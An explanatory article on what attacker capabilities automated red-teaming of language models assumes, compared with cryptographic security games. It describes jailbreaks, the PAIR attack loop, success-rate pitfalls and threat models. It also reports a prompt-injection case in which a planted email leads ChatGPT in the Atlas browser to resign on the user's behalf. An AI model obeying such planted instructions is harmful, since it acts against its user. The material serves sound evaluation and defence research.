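# What Attacker Capabilities Automated Red-Teaming Assumes, and Why It Matters

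## What is automated red-teaming, and why does it need a defined attacker?

Automated red-teaming tests an AI system by having a program attack it. The target (the system under attack) is usually a language model, a program that writes text in reply to text, or a product that contains one. The attacking program is usually a language model too. The result is a number, most often the percentage of attacks that succeeded. Red-teaming in general also includes attacks by people. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US standards institute NIST, defines it as structured testing, often by adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system.

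The term "red-teaming" comes from Cold War exercises that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government, in which a red team played the Soviet Union (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*). Computer security adopted the practice around 1970, when government scientists began trying to break into the government's own machines. They succeeded every time, according to a history quoted by The CyberWire. By 2022, researchers were using language models to attack one another. Developers now publish red-teaming results alongside new models, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5 in June 2026, and NIST has used such results to compare models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones.

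One common kind of attack is the jailbreak, an input with which a user gets a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a developer has trained a model never to explain how stage magicians do their tricks. A user who asks how the sawing-in-half illusion works gets a refusal. If the user then asks for a short story in which a retiring magician teaches the trick to her apprentice, and the model writes it with the method included, the story request is a jailbreak.

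In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. The attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the model will follow them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a case that the company's own automated attacker found in Atlas, a browser in which ChatGPT can click and type for the user. The attacker sends the user an email containing instructions for ChatGPT to write a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, ChatGPT comes across the email, treats the instructions as authoritative, and resigns for the user. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from cases in which the user types the overriding instructions. NIST's evaluators also call it agent hijacking.

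A jailbreaker can learn from each attempt, because they see the model's reply and can try again immediately, while someone who plants text in an email may never find out whether a model read it.

### One run of the loop

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes PAIR, a version of the automated test that is still good to learn from. With the magician's secret as the goal, a run would go like this.

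The tester gives the goal to the attacker model, the language model that writes the attacks, along with instructions about its role and a few examples of approaches that might work. The attacker model writes an attempt, perhaps a question in the voice of a museum curator preparing an exhibition on stage magic. The program sends it to the target, which refuses. A judge, which can be a person, a simple program or a third model, reads the attempt and the answer and marks the attempt as a success or a failure. After a failure, the program passes the attempt, the answer and the mark back to the attacker model, which tries something else, perhaps a short story. The loop stops when the judge marks a success or the attempts run out.

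Chao and colleagues ran thirty of these conversations in parallel for each goal, with at most three attempts in each, so the attacker had at most ninety attempts per goal. The attacker model had access to its whole conversation, while the target received each attempt without the earlier ones. The judge identified jailbreaks for 88% of 100 goals on Vicuna, an open model of the time, 48% on GPT-4 and none on Claude 2.1.

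Those figures depend heavily on the judge. Chao and colleagues compared six candidate judges with the majority verdict of three human experts on 100 pairs of attempts and answers. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, but it called 16% of the harmless answers jailbreaks. Llama Guard did so for only 7%, but it missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. The researchers chose Llama Guard and accepted the misses to stay conservative. False alarms are also a concern in a loop that stops at the first success, because any of up to ninety attempts could trigger one and end the run.

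Other tests are simpler or more complex than this. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, by Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), the simplest method had no revision step. One model wrote half a million questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier found that 3.7% of the questions drew an offensive reply. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe a more complex system, their company's agent, which takes a goal in ordinary language, picks from more than 45 attack methods, runs them and scores the results. They report that this cuts weeks of work to hours. With such an agent, the choice of which attacker to simulate can also pass from the tester to the tool without anyone writing it down.

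### What the success rate counts

The usual summary of a test is the attack success rate, or ASR: the share of attack goals achieved, under a stated rule for counting success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name misleads, because it suggests a share of attacks. An attacker may make dozens of attempts at one goal, and the customary figure still counts that goal once. (The 3.7% from Perez and colleagues is a share of questions, so it is a different sort of number.)

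The counting rule therefore has to include the number of attempts. ASR@N is the share of goals achieved at least once in N attempts each. If a tester makes ten attempts at each of 50 goals and achieves 15 of them at least once, ASR@10 is 30%. For a given attacker, ASR@N never decreases as N increases, because more attempts can only add to the goals achieved. How fast it increases depends on how the chances of success are distributed across the goals.

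Published comparisons sometimes allow one attack more attempts than another. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a paper by Huang and colleagues that reported success rates of 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival called GCG. The new method generated 392 responses per goal, and a goal counted as achieved if the most promising one passed the judge, while GCG got only one response per goal. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. The new method may well be better, but we can't tell from these two percentages.

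Even when two systems are tested under the same rules and scored by the same judge, the comparison can be wrong, because the judge may err in different ways on each system. In an example from the same paper, attacks actually succeed half the time on both systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. But it overcounts successes on one system and undercounts them on the other, so the measured success rates average 60% and 46%.

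### The threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows, can see and can do, and with what resources. Chouldechova and colleagues write it as a triple, (*s*, *D*, *C*). *s* is the true criterion for success, which the judge only approximates. *D* is the distribution of goals, of which the tested goals should be a fair sample. *C* is the conditions, meaning all the constraints, resources and information that govern the attack. Nearly all of the attacker's powers fall under *C*, so the table breaks it down further for the PAIR experiment.

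| Part | What it settles | In the test by Chao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What the attacker wants, and what counts as getting it | Any of 100 listed harmful behaviours, with Llama Guard as judge |
| Knowledge | What the attacker knows about the target and its defences | Nothing about the target's inner workings |
| Access | What the attacker can send, see and change | Text in and a short text answer out, plus the judge's mark |
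| Queries | How many times the attacker may send input | At most 90 per goal |
| Computation | How much computing the attacker can spend | Very little: about 34 seconds and under three cents per success against Vicuna |
| Skill | How good the attacker is at thinking up attempts | Mixtral 8x7B, then a leading open model, with instructions in three styles of persuasion |

An attacker's knowledge and access overlap, and the terms "white-box" and "black-box" cover some of both. An attacker with white-box access sees the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its internal values, while one with black-box access sees only outputs. Many levels of access fall in between. Vassilev and colleagues note that services differ in how much control users have over text generation, and in whether they return the probabilities behind each word along with the text. They also list powers beyond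 sending queries, such as control over documents that the model will read, which prompt injection requires.

Which capabilities are realistic to assume depends on who the attacker is. In *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2024) order attacks by the access they require. Anyone can type a jailbreak into an application's text box, but someone who tampers with a model's training data or internals is more likely to be an insider or an intelligence agency.

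A simulated attacker can also be stronger than real ones in some ways. OpenAI's attacker for Atlas can test a planted text in a simulator before committing to it, and it receives the target's full reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to outside users. If that attacker fails, an outsider of similar skill and persistence would probably fail too. Any attack it finds is real and worth fixing, though an outsider might never have found it.

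Other fields routinely specify the attacker's capabilities. Cryptographers include them in the definition of security. Computer security has a looser practice called adversary emulation. Majumdar and colleagues describe it as testers modelling their tactics on a specific group that might attack the organisation.

### Two reports of 2%

Suppose two laboratories each test their own chatbot on the same 100 forbidden goals, with the same perfectly accurate judge. Both report that "2% of attacks succeeded". Laboratory A made one attempt at each goal, using a ready-made prompt. Laboratory B gave its attacker a thousand attempts at each goal, and the attacker read every answer before writing the next prompt.

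If the percentage in both reports is the share of goals achieved, then a single stock prompt failed on 98 goals in A's test, and an attacker that could learn failed on 98 goals in B's test after a thousand attempts at each. The attacker in B's test would have achieved at most 2% if stopped after one try. But A's result doesn't show how an attacker with a thousand tries and the ability to learn would do against A's chatbot. It might get no further than 2%, or it might achieve every goal. So A has evidence about a casual user who pastes in a prompt from a website and gives up, while B has evidence about a persistent user, at least up to the skill of the attacker in the test. A customer who compared only the percentages would miss this difference and call the two chatbots equally safe.

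"2% of attacks succeeded" is also ambiguous because B might have meant 2% of *attempts*. If B's attacker carried on after each success, it made 100,000 attempts, and 2,000 of them worked. It might have achieved two goals on every attempt and the other 98 never, or it might have achieved all 100 goals twenty times each. In the second case, ASR@1000 is 100% and a patient user can achieve any of the goals.

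In real tests, success rates differ widely depending on what the attacker can do. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that prompt injection against the model, as it operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. In tests of two newer Anthropic models, AI4I (2026) found that fixed templates such as ciphers and role-play succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in roughly 50,000 attempts on each model. Almost all the confirmed jailbreaks came from attackers that rewrote their prompts after refusals, usually within the first one or two rewrites. In those tests, adapting to refusals seems to have mattered more than the number of attempts.

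A test with a weak attacker can still be informative if the target does badly. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, tried publicly available jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek's models and on American ones. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek's models complied in 95 to 100% of tests and the American models in 5 to 12%. The attacker in this test only copies published prompts. A stronger attacker could copy the same prompts, so DeepSeek's models would do at least as badly against one. The American models' lower rate doesn't show how they would do against someone who writes new prompts for them.

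## How does cryptography define an attacker?

In *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988) complained that people called signature schemes "secure" without saying what kind of attack they had in mind. An unforeseen attack could then break a "secure" scheme without proving the claim false. Cryptographers now avoid this by including the attacker in the definition of security. They describe a security game, a formal contest in which a challenger runs the scheme and holds its secrets, and an attacker tries to win under rules that specify what it may ask for and what counts as winning.

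### A guessing game for encryption

An encryption scheme uses a key to turn a message into a ciphertext, which should mean nothing to an eavesdropper. In the symmetric kind, the sender and the receiver share one secret key. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1997), in *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*, define security for it with several games. One of them adapts a definition from *Probabilistic Encryption* by Goldwasser and Micali (1984), and it runs as follows:

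1. The challenger picks a key at random and keeps it secret.
2. The attacker sends the challenger messages of its own choosing, one after another, and gets each one back encrypted.
3. The attacker names two messages of equal length. The challenger picks one of them by tossing a coin, encrypts it and hands over the ciphertext, which is the challenge.
4. The attacker may send more messages for encryption, including the two it has just named.
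5. The attacker guesses which of the two messages the challenge contains, and wins if the guess is right.

The encryption service in steps 2 and 4 is an oracle, meaning the attacker may query it but not look inside. Because the attacker chooses the messages, or plaintexts, cryptographers call this a chosen-plaintext attack. The two messages in step 3 must have equal length because a longer message usually has a longer ciphertext, which would reveal which message was encrypted.

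Anyone can win half the time by tossing a coin. Cryptographers therefore score an attacker by its advantage, which measures how much better it does than guessing. In this game the advantage is a difference between two probabilities:

advantage = P(attacker answers "second" when the challenge contains the second message) − P(attacker answers "second" when it contains the first)

An attacker that ignores the challenge answers "second" equally often in both cases, so its advantage is 0. One that is always right has an advantage of 1. The chance of winning is 1/2 + advantage/2, so an attacker that wins 75% of the time has an advantage of 0.5.

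Suppose a scheme always turns the same message into the same ciphertext. The attacker asks for the encryption of "north", then names "north" and "south" as its two messages. If the challenge matches the ciphertext it already has, the answer is "north", and otherwise it is "south". A single query gives an advantage of 1. A scheme can be secure in this game only if it encrypts the same message differently each time, usually by mixing in fresh random numbers.

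The attacker can win without finding the key or even reading an unknown message, since it wrote both candidates itself. Goldwasser and Micali made winning this easy because a function that is hard to reverse in general might still be easy to reverse for English sentences, or might leak part of the message. They give the example of a card game over the telephone, which is worthless if the encryption reveals a card's suit or colour. They also proved that encryption prevents such leaks if no feasible attacker can tell two ciphertexts apart. An eavesdropper who sees a ciphertext then can't efficiently work out anything about the message that they couldn't have worked out without it.

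The attacker also knows how the scheme works, and only the key is secret. This is Kerckhoffs's principle, after Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learned its design. One practical reason is that users can replace a leaked key quickly, while replacing a leaked design means replacing every device that uses it. Goldwasser and Micali's adversary knows the encryption algorithm, the set of possible messages and how likely each one is. Because attackers know the design, a definition covering every attacker includes those built specifically to defeat the scheme.

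### Forging a signature

A digital signature is a string that the owner of a secret key attaches to a message and that anyone can check with the matching public key. Goldwasser and colleagues ranked attacks on signature schemes from weakest to strongest, based on what the attacker has available.

| Attack | What the attacker has |
|---|---|
| Key-only | The public key |
| Known-message | Also signatures on messages that it did not choose |
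| Generic chosen-message | Signatures on a list of messages that it drew up without using the public key |
| Directed chosen-message | Signatures on a list that it drew up after seeing the public key, but before seeing any signature |
| Adaptive chosen-message | Signatures on messages that it chooses one at a time, in the light of earlier signatures |

They also ranked the ways of breaking a scheme. The worst is recovering the secret key, followed by finding another way to sign any message, forging a signature on one particular message, and forging a signature on some message, even a nonsensical one. They call the last existential forgery and admit that it may be only a minor nuisance to the signer.

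The standard definition of signature security combines the strongest attack with the mildest break. The challenger generates a pair of keys and gives the attacker the public one. The attacker requests signatures on whatever messages it likes, then submits a message with a signature. It wins if the signature passes the check and it never requested a signature on that message. The attacker's advantage is its chance of winning, since this game has no coin to guess. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate how such an attack could arise with the example of a notary public, who has to sign more or less arbitrary documents on demand.

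Michael Rabin's 1979 signature scheme shows how much security depends on the type of attack. The signer publishes a number *n*, the product of two large secret primes. A signature on a message *M* is a number whose square leaves the remainder *M* when divided by *n*. Under a known-message attack, forging a signature on a given message is as hard as factoring *n*. But an attacker who can choose messages for the signer to sign can use the signatures to factor *n*, and can then sign any message.

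In a small example of Rabin's scheme, *n* is 77 and the secret primes are 7 and 11. The attacker picks 10, squares it to get 100, and asks for a signature on 23, the remainder modulo 77. The square roots of 23 modulo 77 are 10, 32, 45 and 67, and the signer can't tell which one the attacker started from. If the signer returns 45, the attacker adds 10 to get 55, which shares the factor 11 with 77. If the signer returns 32, the sum is 42, which shares the factor 7. Either factor gives the attacker both primes. The other two roots reveal nothing, so the attacker tries again with a new number. Each request works with probability one half, and the calculation stays easy when *n* has hundreds of digits. Rabin's scheme is therefore "as hard as factoring" to break for an attacker who has only the public key, but "totally breakable" for one who can also request signatures on chosen numbers.

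### Limits on queries

An attacker with no limits would win most of these games by trying every key, so the definitions limit the attacker's resources. Bellare and colleagues count running time, the number of queries to each oracle and the amount of text that comes back separately. Earlier work had counted queries as part of running time, since making a query takes time. Bellare and colleagues separated the two because an attacker usually finds it harder to obtain genuine pairs of messages and ciphertexts than to compute on its own machine.

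This approach, credited to earlier work by Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway, is called concrete security. A scheme is (*t*, *q*, *ε*)-secure if even the most successful attacker with running time at most *t* and at most *q* queries has an advantage no greater than *ε*.

A standard example is the block cipher, which scrambles blocks of *n* bits. For a given key, a block cipher is a permutation, so two different inputs never give the same output. Proofs are often simpler if one treats the cipher as a random function, whose outputs are independent and can repeat. How many queries can an attacker make before they can tell the two apart?

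In the game for this question, the challenger tosses a coin and sets up either a random permutation or a random function on *n*-bit strings. The attacker sends *q* different inputs and sees the outputs. Its only clue is a repeated output, which proves that it faces the function. Among *q* outputs there are *q*(*q*−1)/2 pairs, and each pair coincides with probability 1/2^*n* if the function is random. The chance of any repeat, and with it the attacker's advantage, is therefore at most

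*q*(*q*−1)/2^(*n*+1).

This is the birthday bound. The same counting of pairs explains why, in a group of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday. Lochbihler, Sefidgar and Bhatt proved the underlying lemma in a form that a computer can check in *Game-based cryptography in HOL* (2017).

With 128-bit blocks and 2^40 queries, about a trillion, the bound is roughly 2^80/2^129 = 2^−49, or one in 560 trillion. With 64-bit blocks and only 2^32 queries, about four billion, the bound is 2^64/2^65, or one half. The actual chance of a repeat is about 39%, since the bound counts some cases more than once. Those blocks total about 34 gigabytes, which a gigabit connection can carry in under five minutes.

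In this game, the number of queries is the only limit on the attacker that matters. The bound holds even for an attacker with unlimited computing power, because the outputs contain nothing useful to analyze before a repeat occurs, so running time doesn't appear in the formula. Choosing inputs cleverly doesn't help either, because every new input to the function gives a fresh random output.

The attacker's advantage also depends on which queries count as attempts to win. Bellare and colleagues construct a deliberately bad scheme that usually encrypts properly but, with probability 1/*q*, sends the message in the clear. In the guessing game above, the attacker gets one challenge, and a leak in any other query only reveals a message it already knows, so its advantage is about 1/*q*. They then make every query a challenge. The attacker sends *q* pairs of messages, and the challenger encrypts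 either the left message in every pair or the right message in every pair. A single leak now reveals which side the challenger chose, and the chance of at least one leak is about 63%, however large *q* is. For *q* = 1,000, the attacker's advantage is about 0.1% in the first game and 63% in the second.

### Decryption before and after the challenge

In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt with the public key, so an encryption oracle adds nothing. A stronger attacker can also get ciphertexts decrypted. Naor and Yung, in *Public-key Cryptosystems Provably Secure against Chosen Ciphertext Attacks*, mention the folklore name "lunch-break attack", after an intruder who uses the decryption machine while its owner is out. Their attacker may submit any ciphertexts it likes, choosing each one based on earlier answers, but loses this access before it names its two messages and receives the challenge.

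Rackoff and Simon (1992), in *Non-Interactive Zero-Knowledge Proof of Knowledge and Chosen Ciphertext Attack*, called it an "artificial constraint" to end the attacker's decryption queries before the target ciphertext arrives. An attacker who learns about ciphertexts from a victim's ordinary, honest behaviour can keep doing so after intercepting the target. In the strongest attack they defend against, the attacker who has received the target ciphertext can still use the decryption oracle on any ciphertext except the target itself, since decrypting that would reveal the answer.

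Lindell's *A Simpler Construction of CCA2-Secure Public-Key Encryption Under General Assumptions* uses the usual labels, CCA1 for the lunch-break attack and CCA2 for the stronger one. Cryptographers also call CCA2 "adaptive", which can mislead, because the CCA1 attacker already adapts to the answers it gets. But the CCA1 attacker can't choose decryption queries based on the challenge.

A CCA2 attacker can use that extra freedom to break Goldwasser and Micali's own encryption scheme. The scheme encrypts a message bit by bit, using a public modulus whose prime factors are secret. A 0 becomes a random square, and a 1 becomes a random square multiplied by a fixed public non-square. Multiplying either kind of number by 4, which is itself a square, changes the number but not the bit it stands for. So the attacker multiplies the first number of the challenge by 4 and submits the result. Because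 this is a different ciphertext from the challenge, the oracle decrypts it and returns the original message, and the attacker wins with one query. The trick doesn't help a CCA1 attacker, who loses access to the oracle before receiving the challenge. Goldwasser and Micali's definition of security doesn't cover either kind of attacker, because its adversary only taps the line passively and has no decryption oracle.

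### Limits on computation

The classical theory limits an attacker's computing power without setting a maximum number of steps. Each scheme has a security parameter *n*, which sets the size of its keys. Larger values make the keys harder to break but slower to use (Keeler and Smyth, *Secrecy and Verifiability*, 2026). The theory covers every attacker that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*^3.

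The attacker's advantage must be negligible, meaning that for every polynomial *p*, it is smaller than 1/*p*(*n*) once *n* is large enough. For example, 2^−*n* is negligible, but 1/*n*^10 is not. An attack with a negligible chance of success still has a negligible chance after a polynomial number of repetitions. The definition also doesn't depend on the make of computer.

The asymptotic definition guarantees security only for key lengths that are "large enough", so it guarantees nothing about the particular length people use. An advantage of 2^(−*n*/100) counts as negligible, yet at *n* = 128 it is about 41%. The definition can also be too strict. An attack that takes *n*^50 steps counts as feasible, although at *n* = 128 that is 2^350 steps, far more than any computer could carry out.

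Bellare (1999), in *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security*, cites this as one reason why the early theory had so little influence on the products people used. Practitioners wanted to know how much computation a scheme could withstand and how long its keys had to be. Concrete bounds answer them. One that Bellare describes concerns the CBC MAC, which attaches a tag to a message so that the recipient can detect tampering. Suppose the attacker has seen *q* correctly tagged messages of *m* blocks each, and the underlying cipher works on blocks of *L* bits. Its chance of forging a tag on a new message is at most

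*ε* + (3*q*^2*m*^2 + 1)/2^*L*.

The first term, *ε*, is the chance of telling the cipher apart from a random function, and it depends on the attacker's running time and number of examples. The second term depends only on the number and length of the messages. With 64-bit blocks and 16-block messages, it is about one in 24,000 after a million messages and 75% after 134 million. A bank could use this to work out how often to change its keys.

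### Every attacker and one attacker

Cryptographers can't test a scheme against every possible attacker, so they use a type of proof called a reduction. Bellare explains it with a hypothetical program that breaks the scheme. The proof supplies a wrapper that turns this program into one that solves a mathematical problem, such as factoring a large number. If no feasible program can factor such numbers, then no feasible program can break the scheme. The proof doesn't depend on how the hypothetical program works, so it also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

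OAEP, a method of preparing messages for RSA encryption that Bellare designed with Phillip Rogaway, is an example. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher published a chosen-ciphertext attack on PKCS#1, an encryption standard that Netscape and other browsers used. The company behind the standard switched to OAEP, which already had a proof against chosen-ciphertext attacks. According to Bellare, the designers had not thought of Bleichenbacher's attack, but it failed against their scheme anyway. (Victor Shoup found a gap in the proof in 2001, and other cryptographers then closed it for RSA.)

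All this depends on the hardness assumption that no feasible program can factor large numbers. Goldwasser and Micali acknowledged that complexity theory could not prove the problems they needed were hard, so they assumed this hardness, noting that some problems in number theory had resisted enormous effort for centuries. Cryptographers therefore also rely on failed attacks as evidence. But their failed attacks are concentrated on a few famous problems, and reductions extend the resulting confidence to many schemes.

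A proof also covers only the attacks that its game allows. Bellare's list of attacks that the usual games leave out includes timing attacks, which exploit how long a device takes to compute. The proof doesn't cover faulty software or stolen passwords either.

A test runs one attacker. Write Adv(A) for the advantage of that attacker, and Adv(*t*, *q*) for the highest advantage of any attacker with running time *t* and *q* queries. If A keeps within those limits, and the scheme has a valid proof with bound *ε*, then

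Adv(A) ≤ Adv(*t*, *q*) ≤ *ε*.

A test estimates the left side of the inequality, and a proof supplies the right side. If A wins often, Adv(*t*, *q*) is at least that high, and so is the advantage for any class of attackers with more time or queries. If A never wins, the inequality establishes only that Adv(*t*, *q*) is at least zero, which was already known. Without a proof, it could still be anything up to 1. A failed attack can be evidence that attacks are hard to find, especially if the attacker was capable and persistent, but it does not show that every attacker in the class would fail.

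Sometimes a proven bound nearly matches a known attack. For the CBC MAC, Bellare compares the bound above with an attack by Preneel and van Oorschot that succeeds after about 2^(*L*/2) messages. The proof rules out success with many fewer messages, so the two results together establish roughly how many an attacker needs.

Language models can now play the attacker in these games. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models could break 191 cryptographic schemes. A model gets the scheme's source code, in keeping with Kerckhoffs's principle, while a separate machine holds the secrets and answers only the queries that the game permits. The model has two hours to write an attack program, which the researchers then run against fresh keys. In guessing games, the program must win at least 17 of 20 rounds, which random guessing would achieve about 0.1% of the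 time. Most tests of chatbots lack such an exact definition of winning.

One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, refuted a published proof. KINDI, a key-exchange scheme, omits a standard safeguard against chosen-ciphertext attacks because its designers believed they had proved it unnecessary. Their proof relied on the claim that only one ciphertext could decrypt to a given key. Mythos 5 found that slightly altered ciphertexts could decrypt to the same key, and used this to recover the secret key through decryption queries.

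The failures are just as informative, because 49 of the schemes have known practical attacks, so a model that fails on one of these has missed an attack that exists. In two hours, Mythos 5 broke 42 of the 49, and GLM-5.2, the weakest of the five models, broke 32. None of the five broke SIKE within that time. SIKE had reached the fourth round of a NIST competition before mathematicians broke it. When Fluri and colleagues gave Mythos 5 sixteen hours per scheme, it broke 47, including SIKE after 8.9 hours.

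Those hours are mostly spent finding and writing an attack, and the formal definitions don't limit that time. Bellare and colleagues count the attacker's running time and the size of its program, but not the work of inventing the program. Their maximum therefore includes programs nobody has written yet. On the DME scheme, Mythos 5 worked out the key formula within its two hours but had no time left to turn it into code. With sixteen hours, it finished the program, which then broke the scheme in seconds.

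## Which parts of the cryptographic definition fit a language model?

Jailbreaking looks a lot like a security game. The tester is the challenger, who sets up the target and names a harmful goal *G*. The attacker sends prompts and reads the answers, so the target is its oracle. The attacker wins if a judge decides that an answer fulfills *G*.

The usual formula for this appears in *Characterizing and Evaluating the Reliability of LLMs against Jailbreak Attacks*, by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024). The attacker looks for a prompt *P* that comes close to achieving

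sup over all *P* of Pr[Judge(*G*, *R*) = True], where *R* is the target's answer to *P*.

"Sup" is the highest value that the probability reaches or approaches across all texts *P* of any length. The formula uses a probability because chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get different answers. If the target always gives the same answer to a given prompt, the task is just to find a prompt whose answer the judge accepts.

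The formula describes only the target and puts no limit on the attacker's queries, time or knowledge. The maximum includes prompts that nobody could find in a lifetime of searching. The formula also doesn't give a real attacker's chance of success. If the best prompt works 1% of the time, an attacker who knows it and sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, while an attacker who never finds it may never succeed.

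The formula does not specify how many queries an attacker may make or what access it has to the model, so the public leaderboard described in *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) has to list both in separate columns. Against one small Llama model protected by a filter for garbled text, one attack averages 25 queries, another 2,205 and a third 12.8 million, though the 25-query attack also started from text carried over from earlier attacks. Some of these attackers see only text and others see the model's weights, but all are trying to solve the same formula. Some newer papers state the limits in a separate threat model, as *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) does with black-box access and a fixed number of attempts per goal.

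A definition closer to cryptography would take the maximum over attackers instead of prompts:

max over attackers *A* with at most *q* queries, running time *t* and a stated kind of access, of Pr[*A* wins].

In a signature game, Adv(*t*, *q*) is the highest probability of success that any attacker can achieve with running time *t* and *q* queries to the signing oracle. The same definition can be applied to a language model, with the chatbot as the oracle. Testing with one attacker gives only a lower bound on this quantity, because another attacker with the same time and number of queries might succeed more often.

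### What carries over

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) defines a full game of this kind. Four switches determine whether the attacker can see the model, tamper with the training data, insert text into the material the model reads, and query the model before its final attempt. The third switch covers prompt injection. The attacker wins if the final answer violates a condition φ, which covers whether an answer is correct, useful and harmless. Since models sometimes fail without any attacker, the advantage is the attacker's success rate minus the failure rate in ordinary use. If a model gives bad answers 3% of the time in ordinary use and 40% of the time under attack, the advantage is 0.37.

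Query counts and adaptivity also apply to language models. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) estimated how many bits of information each reply gave about whether an attack was succeeding, and compared this with the number of queries that attacks needed on seven models. For attackers that revised their prompts in response to feedback, doubling the leakage roughly halved the number of queries needed. An attacker needed about a thousand queries when it saw only the answers, about a hundred when it also saw the probabilities behind each word, and a few dozen when it saw the model's full reasoning. Attackers that only paraphrased a stock request needed far more queries, and extra leakage didn't help them in the same way.

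Kaneko and Baldwin also offer a proof that any attacker needs at least log₂(1/*ε*)/*I* queries to reduce its chance of failure to *ε*, where *I* is the most bits one reply can leak. This can't be right in general. If a reply fully reveals a yes-or-no secret, it leaks one bit and one query is enough, but the formula gives a minimum of nearly seven queries for a 1% failure rate. The experiments are better evidence here than the theorem.

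### What does not carry over

A cryptographer can make attacks harder by raising the security parameter, which lengthens the keys. Language models have no known equivalent. More refusal training may help, but no theorem connects the amount of training to an attacker's chance of success. *Let Them Steal* (2026) defines a game for attackers who copy a model by querying it, and the game includes a "security parameter". However, this parameter only fixes the query budget, so raising it gives the attacker more queries.

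A language model's security also has no hardness assumption to reduce to. Jailbreaking a chatbot does not imply a way to solve a problem believed to be hard, such as factoring. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) lists the defences that developers use instead: training on known attacks, training against simulated disturbances inside the model, separate classifiers, and random changes to the input. None of these lets anyone calculate how secure the system is. Villa and colleagues prove that a secure generator and a secure filter combine into a secure system, but they assume that both parts are secure.

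The winning condition is harder to apply to a language model. A signature scheme has a definite test for whether a forgery succeeds, but "harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers usually have another language model decide whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues point out that a defence could run the same judge on its own answers, block whatever the judge flags, and get a perfect score. The best of the six judges compared in *JailbreakBench* agreed with the experts' majority verdict on only 90.7% of examples. Villa and colleagues accept that no program can compute φ, so running their game requires a fallible substitute.

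The last mismatch concerns the inputs an attacker may use. Before chatbots, research on attacking AI systems concentrated on image classifiers, and a common rule let the attacker change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. The rule makes sense because labeling a cat picture "dog" is a mistake only if the altered picture still shows a cat. Jailbreaks have no such limit, because the developer wants the model never to produce the harmful answer, so any input text is a legitimate attack. Even "please repeat" followed by a harmful passage counts, though it reveals nothing new.

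Cryptographers don't restrict the content of the attacker's messages much either, but their proofs cover every possible message. A tester without a proof has to search for attacks, and Rando and colleagues argue that this search has become harder. With images, an attacker could follow the classifier's gradient, which shows how each small change to the image affects the error, and automated attacks beat people. Text comes in discrete pieces, which makes gradients harder to use, and as of early 2025 human experts still found the worst jailbreaks.

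A bound on inputs may not be enough to make the field's problems solvable. Rando and colleagues say that defending image classifiers against small pixel changes remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. They also report a contrary view that jailbreaks are conceptually simpler, because the defender only has to prevent one kind of behaviour, while an image classifier has to get every class right. They advise researchers to state whether a paper studies a real-world danger or a scientific question, and to use narrow, formal problems for scientific questions.

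### Three formal attempts

*Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025) narrows the problem by fixing the prompt. Its "jailbreak oracle" is a procedure that decides whether a prompt can produce a jailbreak, so it has little to do with cryptographic oracles. The tester specifies a model, a prompt, a method of picking words, a judge and a likelihood threshold. The oracle must determine whether any answer is both harmful according to the judge and at least as likely as the threshold. Long answers are generally less likely than short ones, so the tester sets the threshold as a fraction of the typical likelihood for an answer of that length.

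If a model picks each token from ten candidates, there are 10^20 possible answers of just 20 tokens, too many to check. Lin and colleagues' program, BOA, first samples some answers normally. If none is a jailbreak, it explores less likely continuations, starting with those that a scoring function rates as most promising. Any harmful answer it finds proves that the model can produce one, provided the judge that labeled it harmful can be trusted. If BOA finds none, that result holds only for the answers it searched.

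Even a complete search could miss a dangerous prompt, because the threshold applies to each answer separately. Suppose a model gives one stock refusal half the time, and otherwise gives one of a million equally likely harmful answers of the same length. The typical likelihood, as Lin and colleagues define it, is then about 0.25. If the threshold is one hundredth of that, every harmful answer falls far below it, so the procedure reports no jailbreak even though the model answers harmfully half the time. The procedure also leaves out the attacker's main activity, looking for a better prompt.

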